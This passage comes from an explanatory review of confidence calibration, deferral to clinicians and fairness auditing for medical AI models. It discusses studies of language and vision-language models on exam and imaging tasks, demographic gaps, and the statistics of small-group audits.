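| Photographs, age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Speech, women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Speech, men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Calibrating for each group made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues' explanation is that the model was worse at recognising some groups, so those groups needed larger sets to reach equal coverage, and people find larger sets less helpful. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 occupations. The researchers recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage.

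The evidence for that recommendation is mixed. A third type of set, designed to have a chosen average size, was almost the same size for men's and women's biographies. Yet it raised the odds of a correct answer by 91% for women and 42% for men, a gap as large as the one with equal coverage. The two values of 0.91 in the table also weren't statistically significant, so the sets may not have harmed anyone.

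Equal set sizes also have a drawback in medicine. If a model is less accurate on women's scans, keeping their sets as small as men's will leave out the true diagnosis more often. That could be worse than a long list if the missing diagnosis is dangerous.

### How people respond to a model's confidence

Many systems show users the model's confidence and let them decide when to overrule the model. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles. After giving a first answer, each person saw advice from a simulated AI with low, medium or high confidence and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time.

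When confidence was high for correct advice and low for incorrect advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When this was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept high-confidence advice that was wrong and reject low-confidence advice that was right.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues called an individual answer calibrated if it was right and had high confidence, or was wrong and had low confidence. But a calibrated model should still be wrong on about a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so no real model could provide such reliable signals.

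People don't seem to notice bad calibration without being told about it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that participants relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one. In a second experiment, telling people about the miscalibration helped them detect it.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that people became better calibrated after seeing a model's original, miscalibrated confidence, but not after seeing recalibrated confidence. Average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who saw the original confidence, and went from 0.062 to 0.068 among those who saw the recalibrated version. These figures measure how well people judged their own uncertainty, not how many correct decisions they made, so they don't show that a hospital should leave a model miscalibrated.

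A model can also report its past accuracy. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to judge, in one of five ways, whether people earned more than $80,000 a year.

- They had no AI help.
- They saw the AI's prediction.
- They saw the prediction and had learned beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate.
- They saw the prediction with the AI's confidence in it.
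- They saw the prediction with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people.

For the last version, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by where the first model made mistakes. Each participant judged 40 people and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was wrong about eight of them, and the researchers chose these eight so that its confidence was misleadingly high for four.

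Behzad and colleagues found that any information about the AI's performance led to better decisions than none. Both the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people helped participants tell when to trust it, and the accuracy information seemed to work slightly better.

A later article by members of the same team, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), uses results from a 272-person study to make recommendations for doctors. It reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 summary. Stating its accuracy on similar cases did help, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Both accounts support providing information about similar cases, but the evidence comes from members of the public guessing incomes. A hospital would also need enough labelled cases of each kind to calculate accuracy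 on similar cases, and it may not have enough for a small group of patients.

### Doctors who followed wrong classifications

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that a model is wrong when they can see what happens to their patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

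The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
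| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' ratings for the patients labeled "lowly sensitive" were about right, but the physicians still treated far fewer of these patients. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the wrong label led to about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 of them.

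The physicians' choices made the mistake harder to discover. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment, so they saw only about three who went without the drug. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because their decisions determined which outcomes they could learn from.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to think that the AI was untested. In practice, doctors also have a patient's history and symptoms to go on. The experiments show that a doctor's presence isn't enough to correct a model's mistakes, but they can't show whether a warning would have helped, because the AI never stated its confidence.

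Doctors did better with a more familiar task in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*. Forty-five eye doctors judged 120 photographs alone, then again at least a week later with help from an AI whose answers were wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%. With the AI's help, they correctly judged 63.9% of the photographs it got right and 47.9% of those it got wrong. Trainees improved more than experts. Some of the gain could have come from seeing the photographs a second time.

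An AI's explanations aren't a reliable safeguard. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of studies, which found that an AI that gives reasons can gain doctors' trust even when its advice is wrong.

### When there are too few specialists

Deferral may send the most work to the places least able to handle it. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans a month from a city hospital and 1,000 from a rural clinic. It defers 10% of the city scans but 40% of the rural ones, because its labelled data included few rural patients. The city's radiologists can review 200 scans a month, and the clinic's can review only 100. All 100 deferred city scans are reviewed on time, while 300 of the 400 deferred rural scans must wait. Jones and colleagues leave the downsides of deferral, and of deferring some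 groups more often, to future research.

The usual reply is that deferring an uncertain case to a clinician is better than letting the model guess. If the model would be right about 70% of those 300 patients, acting on its guesses would give 90 of them a wrong diagnosis. But deferring is better only if clinicians see the patients in time. A month's wait may be safe with a slow-growing tumour, but not with sepsis.

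The hospital could account for the delay by lowering the threshold for rural patients. If the burden of a review there is four times as great once the harm of waiting is included, the earlier calculation gives a threshold of 80% instead of 95%. That may be the best use of the radiologists available, but it means accepting more mistakes for rural patients because they have fewer specialists. It would be better to send some scans to the city, where radiologists have time to review another 100, and to prioritize the most urgent cases.

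Each review also produces an expert label for a group that has few of them. But these are selective labels. They come only from cases where the model was uncertain, so they can't reveal its confident mistakes. The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the cases it doesn't defer. In the first example, a fifth of the model's confident predictions about women were wrong. If the hospital reviewed the scans for 14 of those predictions, chosen at random, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

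## Confidence in large pretrained medical models

Many newer medical systems start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from enormous amounts of text or images. Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), while vision-language models learn to connect images with text. These models can often answer medical questions without any labelled examples of the task, but this does not necessarily solve the problem of scarce labels.

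These systems can be very good at diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors that asks about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

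The physicians worked alone, and the comparison didn't include the specialist teams who often handle such difficult cases. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the underlying models. Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that stronger models like these accounted for much of the improvement.

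MAI-DxO still got about 52 of the 304 complex cases wrong. Its 83% accuracy doesn't show a doctor which diagnoses to doubt. A confidence score for each diagnosis could, but only if the scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

An ordinary classifier gives a probability for each disease, but a language model produces text, so researchers have to choose how to get a confidence score from it.

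The first option is the token probability. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible next one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. This is harder with free text, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. If a model gives "heart attack" 45% and "myocardial infarction" 40%, its confidence in that diagnosis is 85%. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning first. The final letter then depends on that reasoning, so its probability can be close to 100% even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to another answer.

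Another option is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the rating as text, like the rest of its answer. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, warn that the rating may reflect both the model's uncertainty and how it follows instructions.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Byun and colleagues collected 20 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 16 of the 20 mean "pneumonia", the confidence is 80%. This takes much more computing, and it can't detect a consistent mistake, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it 20 times and get a confidence of 100%.

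### Results on exam questions

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the first two options on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They tested nine models of the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generation, but not Claude or Gemini, which didn't provide token probabilities at the time. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether or not their answers were right.

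The study used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability, and GPT-4o had the highest value on both.

Even GPT-4o's token probabilities were better for ranking answers than for estimating the chance that an answer was right. The cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers rounded to 100%. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time above the cut-off and 66% of the time below it, and an answer with a token probability of 97% fell below it. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10, about the same as if it had stated its overall accuracy, 89%, as its confidence in every answer.

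In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each question, they showed the model its answer and asked how certain it was.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
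| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Each ECE is an average over specialties with only 100 questions each, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore meaningless, but GPT-4o looks worse than either. Calibration also varied by specialty, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues didn't control for how hard the questions were, which may explain part of this variation.

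A model with a low ECE can still be almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found that GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 5.4% higher for right answers than for wrong ones, too little to guide a clinical decision.

A high share of confident errors does not by itself show that a model is poorly calibrated. If a model gives every answer 98% confidence and is right 98% of the time, it is calibrated, but all of its errors are confident. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's safety-critical errors, and 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, came with self-rated confidence of at least 8 out of 10. To judge the models' calibration, we also need to know how many right answers got such ratings.

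GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and their makers have since released newer models. No calibration figures on medical questions appear to exist yet for the newest ones.

### Results on medical images

Byun and colleagues asked eight open vision-language models questions about radiology images and measured confidence by agreement between 20 answers. The number after each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

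| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

Every model was overconfident, and larger ones weren't reliably better calibrated. Accuracy rose by 9 points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, but so did confidence. Telling the models to reason step by step made little difference.

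*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes overconfidence to the training after pretraining, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The paper cites evidence that this training makes models more accurate but also inflates their confidence. A likely reason resembles the problem with pseudo-labels. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each token actually comes next. If later training rewards only the best answer, the model scores highest by putting all of its probability on that answer, even when another has a 20% chance of being right.

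Medical training doesn't always make calibration worse, though. In *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of eye images, general multimodal language models had an average ECE of 0.44 for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Medical ones had an ECE of 0.19, about the same as models that process only images. For glaucoma, general models had an ECE of 0.26 and medical ones had 0.18.

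Simpler models that match an image to a short description can be even better calibrated. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), three of them had average ECEs of 0.044 to 0.067 for diabetic retinopathy before any correction. These tests were in-domain, meaning the test images resembled the training images, so the calibration errors could be larger at a new hospital.

### What recalibration can and can't fix

Byun and colleagues got much better results by recalibrating the models than by changing the prompts. One of their methods, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's raw confidence into the accuracy observed on labelled examples. For open-ended questions, it cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. When each bin held the same number of answers, the error fell only to 0.100, so 0.042 may understate the remaining error.

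Platt scaling doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence. On questions with a fixed set of answers, InternVL3 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 both before and after scaling. When the ranking is this close to chance, recalibration gives nearly every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. That is better calibrated than 95%, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which answers a radiologist should check.

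Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a second signal. They altered the image and measured how the model's answers changed, to detect answers that weren't based on the image. Combining this signal with the original confidence raised the AUROC by 5.3 points on average, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions. The combined method still needs labelled answers to learn how much weight to give each signal.

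### Group gaps in a chest X-ray model

A model can differ in accuracy between groups without differing in calibration, and vice versa. If it is right about 90% of men and 80% of women, and its average confidence matches those rates, doctors can see that it is less reliable for women. But if it is right about 85% of each group, with an average confidence of 85% for men and 95% for women, it is equally accurate for both and overconfident only about women.

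Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The model learned from chest X-rays and their radiology reports, without separate disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it compares how well an X-ray matches "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". On 666 Stanford X-rays, its ranking of patients by likelihood of disease was about as accurate as radiologists' judgments or more accurate, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings. But its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than three radiologists' rates did.

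In data from a Boston hospital, CheXzero wrongly gave ill patients "no finding" about 20 percentage points more often for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In Spanish data, the rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients for 45 of the 48.

The study's *p*-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, overstate the evidence. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the same 666 X-rays, which can make even a small difference look certain. If this test set has the same racial mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 of its images are from Black patients.

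These are gaps in error rates at a threshold, so different disease rates could explain some of them, as in the earlier dispute over chest X-rays. In the Boston data, groups with more missed disease again tended to have fewer false alarms. CheXzero's features could also be used to predict whether a patient was aged 18 to 40 (AUROC 0.94) or Black (0.78), while radiologists did barely better than chance at identifying a patient's race. Yang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their results can't show whether disease rates explain any of the gaps.

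Learning without disease labels did not make CheXzero consistently fairer than a conventional model trained on labels. The two models had almost the same AUROC on the Boston data, and CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups there, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on data from other hospitals. Even without disease labels, label bias can enter through CheXzero's training reports, which omit whatever the radiologists missed.

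### Changing only the patient's race or sex

Another way to test a model is to give it the same case several times, changing only the patient's stated race or sex. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on 286 published cases. They concluded that the models showed racial and sex biases, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning might reduce them.

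The study gives little evidence that these models diagnose radiology cases less accurately because of a patient's stated race or sex. Ten of the 216 comparisons between racial and ethnic groups were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 11. The design implies 72 comparisons between the sexes. Four were significant, which is also about what chance would produce. The largest difference in accuracy between two groups under the same conditions was only 3.6 percentage points.

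A broader test had much worse results. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, which tested 16 language models with 100 questions about a patient's healthcare costs or risk of death. A model passed a question if its prediction stayed the same regardless of the patient's race, ethnicity or sex. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

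The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The right diagnosis for a fixed set of findings rarely depends on race, but costs and death rates do differ between groups. A model could correctly predict lower costs for Black patients and still do harm if a hospital treats cost as a measure of need, as in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. A small change in a prediction also affects the MedGuard score as much as a large one.

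This kind of test measures consistency, not calibration. A model that ignores ethnicity predicts the same risk for patients who differ only in ethnicity, but the diabetes model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and Black people. A model that changes its answer may be responding to a real difference in risk or to a stereotype, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* measured stated confidence in 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, using newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The demographic cues had tiny effects on confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude's confidence was 0.3 to 0.4 points higher for the non-White groups, and GPT-5.4's was about 0.5 points higher for Hispanic patients. Stable confidence is reassuring only if the models are equally accurate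 for every group. If a model's accuracy were 10 percentage points lower on one group's real X-rays, its confidence should be lower for that group too.

### Where labels are still scarce

A pretrained model may be able to give an answer without labels, but a hospital still needs labels to adapt, recalibrate and test it.

The smallest labelled datasets are now the examples that users put in a prompt. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) varied the demographic mix of these examples when models judged whether skin lesions were malignant and looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The models learned each group's disease rate from the examples. If five of ten example men have cancer but only one of ten example women does, a model may predict cancer as if it were five times as common in men. Some differences in performance between groups remained after controlling for disease rates.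 Xu and colleagues recommend matching the rates in the examples to the real ones, both overall and within each group, which requires knowing the real rates.

Fine-tuning (further training on a hospital's own labelled cases) needs more labels and can have the same problems as training a model from scratch. It can also make the model's confidence less reliable. Byun and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on radiology data improved accuracy but often worsened calibration.

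Recalibration can fail a minority group even when it works on average. Suppose a hospital has experts check 300 of a model's answers, 270 about the majority group and 30 about a minority. The model is 98% confident every time, but it is right 90% of the time for the majority and 70% for the minority. Platt scaling would lower its confidence to 88% for everyone, which matches its overall accuracy but is 2 points too low for the majority and 18 points too high for the minority. The hospital could recalibrate for each group separately, but with only 30 answers about the minority, it could estimate the model's accuracy for that group only to within about 16 points.

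### Does more data solve the problem?

Some evidence suggests that broad pretraining helps. *FoMoH* (2025) compared models pretrained on health records with simpler ones. For predicting a type of fatty liver disease, the best pretrained model had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.650 for the best simple model. For deaths in hospital, the figures were 0.929 and 0.882. A simple model was slightly better at predicting readmission, at 0.750 compared with 0.741. Ranking patients more accurately from the same labels could help groups with few labelled cases, but these figures don't show how much each group gained.

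Larger language models also look better calibrated on exam questions. Bentegeac and colleagues found average calibration errors below 10% for GPT-4o and above 40% for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model they tested. Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. A model that is always 95% confident has an expected calibration error of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.04 when it is right 91% of the time, but in both cases its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

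A model that is equally confident on every case will be more overconfident on harder ones. In Horiuchi and colleagues' study, GPT-5 was right about 81% of the time when it got written descriptions of the images, but only about 50% of the time when it had to read the images itself. A model with those accuracies and a constant confidence of 95% would be about 14 points too confident with the descriptions and 45 points too confident with the images. Good results on exam questions therefore can't show that a hospital can trust a model's confidence about scans.

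Companies rarely publish enough detail about their pretraining data to show which patients the data cover. Researchers can count the Black patients in a hospital's labelled dataset, but not those in the text used to train a commercial language model. If that text describes a disease mainly as it appears in men, the model may be confidently wrong about women, and researchers cannot check for this by looking at the training data.

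The training data may also include the test questions. The cases Horiuchi and colleagues used were published between 1998 and October 2024, and the models' training data ran until September 2024 or January 2025, so the models could have been trained on almost all of the answers. When a model has memorized an answer, its high confidence is justified, which makes its calibration look good. It may be just as confident about a new patient whose diagnosis it has not memorized.

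## Testing for unfairness when expert labels are scarce

A hospital needs a fairness audit to find out whether a model works equally well for all of its own patients, because the developer's published results can't show this. The audit tests whether the model's performance differs between groups, and it requires expert labels for patients in each group. With few labels, an audit can easily miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist. The hospital can reduce both risks by deciding what to compare before it pays for labels and by choosing carefully which patients to label.

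### Choosing what to compare

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose the measure by asking who acts on a model's output and which error does the most harm. They apply these questions to three common uses of clinical models.

| | Readmission to hospital | Sepsis warning | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the score | Discharge planners and case managers | Nurses and emergency teams | Intensive care doctors |
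| What a high score leads to | Home visits and early follow-up | Blood tests and antibiotics | Closer monitoring and talks with the family about the aims of care |
| Harm if the score is too low | The patient goes home without support | Treatment starts late | Doctors notice the decline late |
| Harm if the score is too high | Staff time goes to people who don't need it | Unnecessary antibiotics, and staff who start to ignore alarms | Talks about limiting treatment come too early |
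| What to compare between groups | Missed cases | Missed cases at a fixed alarm rate | Calibration |

According to the evidence cited for sepsis, each hour's delay in giving antibiotics to a patient in septic shock lowers survival by about 7.6%, so a group whose cases the model often misses is in immediate danger. Missed cases have to be measured at a fixed alarm rate because any model can miss fewer cases by raising more alarms. The score for death in hospital is different because doctors use the predicted risk itself. If a model gives one group an 80% risk when the real risk is 50%, families may hear that there is little hope, even if the model ranks the patients perfectly.

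*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 articles. Only 19 came from healthcare, and only one, the subgroup net benefit of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, was about whether a model leads to better decisions for patients. Matos and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by asking whether the recorded labels are an acceptable standard, whether the model's users see a probability or a yes-or-no answer, and which kind of performance matters. The table gives their advice on some of the best-known ones.

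| What the auditor compares | Advice |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended, together with a measure of calibration |
| Share flagged, among patients with the same legitimate risk factors | Recommended, if those factors mean the same in each group |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended, if the model has a clear clinical purpose |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group |
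| True and false positive rates | Use with caution, and report both |
| Equalised odds as a single number | Inadvisable |
| Overall accuracy | Inadvisable |

These ratings are expert judgements, and Matos and colleagues want them tested with simulations and real data. The reasons for the ratings are mostly easy to follow. If 5% of a group has a disease, a model that predicts nobody has it misses every case but is still 95% accurate for that group. A single number for equalised odds combines missed cases with false alarms, so it doesn't show which kind of harm a group suffers.

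When labels are unfair, Matos and colleagues prefer measures that don't use them, such as the share of each group that the model flags. They suggest that such a measure might have exposed the bias in the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Simply comparing the shares flagged wouldn't have, because the algorithm automatically flagged a larger share of Black patients than of White ones. The bias shows up only in a comparison of equally ill patients, the second measure in the table. That comparison needs a trustworthy record of illness, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem of unfair labels.

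An auditor also has to decide how big a gap matters. Matos and colleagues point out that a gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60, although both gaps are 0.10. They would rather set a minimum performance that a model must reach for every group than require equal results.

### Why small groups look miscalibrated

Few audits check calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, found that 184 studies compared some measure of performance between groups, but only nine considered calibration. Audits that do check it can find unfairness where there is none, because the expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be higher for small groups even when the model is equally well calibrated for everyone.

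Suppose a model is 80% confident about each of ten scans, and it is perfectly calibrated. On average it gets eight right, but in any one set of ten it may well get seven or nine. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.10. Because the ECE uses absolute values, results that are too high and too low don't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap in a bin is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

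where *c* is the confidence and *n* is the number of cases in the bin. The second square root is the standard error, which measures how much the accuracy varies by chance. With ten cases at 80% confidence, the average gap is about 0.10. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.01. If an auditor tests a perfectly calibrated model on 5,000 men and 50 women, spread over the same bins, the ECE will be about ten times as high for women.

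*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that this bias is worst when calibration is good. In one example, a model's true error at a certain predicted risk is 0.010, but the average measured error is 0.025. Where the true error is 0.045, the average measured error is 0.047, because chance rarely makes an error that large look like an error in the opposite direction. The better calibrated a model is, the more likely an auditor is to conclude wrongly that it fails a small group.

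In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained skin cancer models on a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photographs of skin lesions, which had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. The models ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures, calculated in the usual way, were significantly worse for dark skin. These differences disappeared when the researchers randomly cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

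That alone doesn't prove the differences were false, because a smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases for which they knew the true probabilities. The ECE and the maximum calibration error (the gap in the worst bin) both rose as the test set shrank, even for perfectly calibrated predictions. The effect was small for badly miscalibrated predictions, whose real errors were much larger than the chance ones. Small test sets are therefore most misleading after recalibration, when a developer is likely to be checking whether the fix worked for everyone.

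The study also does not show that the models were equally well calibrated for dark skin. Only 1,494 of the images had a recorded skin tone, so about 70 of those were of dark skin. If each test set held a fifth of those 70, it had about 14, far too few to rule out a serious problem.

### Correcting the calibration error

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) suggests testing the same number of people from each group, or using a calibration measure that doesn't depend on sample size. Equal numbers are easy to arrange but require discarding labels from the larger group. An auditor can keep most of that information by averaging the results over many random subsets of the larger group.

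Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead estimate how much of the measured error comes from chance. They measure the average distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal, which is similar to the ECE but doesn't need bins. Their plug-in method treats the measured errors as the true ones, calculates how much chance would inflate them in a new sample, and subtracts that amount. This usually removes too little, because the measured errors are already inflated.

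The inversion method finds the true error that would produce the measured error on average. For example, if the measured gap is 5 percentage points all along the curve, with a standard error of 5 points, the corrected gap is about 3.6 points. If the measured gap is below 4 points with the same standard error, the corrected gap is zero, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large on average. Researchers can apply either method separately at each point or once to the whole curve.

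Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried the corrections on data from a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They built a good model from 8,830 patients and a poor one from 500, then tested both on random samples of different sizes from the remaining patients. The table shows the average calibration error, in percentage points, before and after inverting the whole curve.

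| Patients in the test | Good model, measured | Good model, corrected | Poor model, measured | Poor model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The good model's measured error was 1.30 points with 500 patients, three times as high as with 32,000 patients from the same pool. If the 500 had been a minority group and the 32,000 the majority, an auditor could have concluded that the model was failing the minority. But almost all of the 1.30 was chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of about 1.20 points with 500 patients.

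The correction reduces the upward bias but doesn't remove it, since 0.67 is still well above 0.39. These figures are also averages over 100 repetitions, while a hospital runs its audit once, and the correction doesn't make a small sample more informative. In simulations of miscalibrated models, the correction changed the estimate's typical distance from the true value by between a 7% decrease and a 10% increase, depending on how the researchers drew the curve.

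A simpler check is to subtract the share of a group's members who had the disease from the group's average predicted risk, and keep the sign of the difference. Chance errors in either direction then cancel on average, so small groups don't look systematically worse. But real errors can cancel too, so it is also worth drawing a calibration plot with margins of error for each group.

### The smallest gap an audit can find

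The opposite mistake is to conclude that there is no gap because the audit found no significant one. Suppose a model finds 27 of 30 ill men and 24 of 30 ill women. The true positive rates are 90% and 80%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 points in women's favour to 28 points in men's, which is too wide to show whether the model is fair.

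A hospital can work out in advance what an audit could detect. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the audit would have a good chance of finding, usually 80%. For true positive rates, Roy and colleagues calculate it as

$$\text{Minimum detectable difference} = 2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the expected rate and *n* counts only the ill people in the smallest group. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. The table assumes a true positive rate of about 80% and a disease that affects 5% of people.

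| Ill people in each group | Minimum detectable difference | People to label in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 points | 200 |
| 30 | 29 points | 600 |
| 100 | 16 points | 2,000 |
| 250 | 10 points | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 20,000 |

The formula is only approximate for very small groups, and it assumes the groups are the same size. If one group is much larger than the other, the detectable difference is about 30% smaller. Even so, a hospital with a few hundred labels can detect only very large differences between groups in how often a rare disease is missed. It might do better to compare false positive rates, which are estimated from healthy people, who are far more numerous, but only if false alarms matter for the decision.

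Roy and colleagues show that an audit that finds no significant gaps can be misleading. They simulated patients with 16 diseases and audited the models for gaps by age, sex, race, income and 11 other characteristics. Because the patients are simulated, the results describe how audits behave, not how fair real models are to real patients. For age, the average gap in error rates was 11 points, and it wasn't significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 ill people, so the minimum detectable difference was 33 points and the audit was unlikely to detect a gap of 11.

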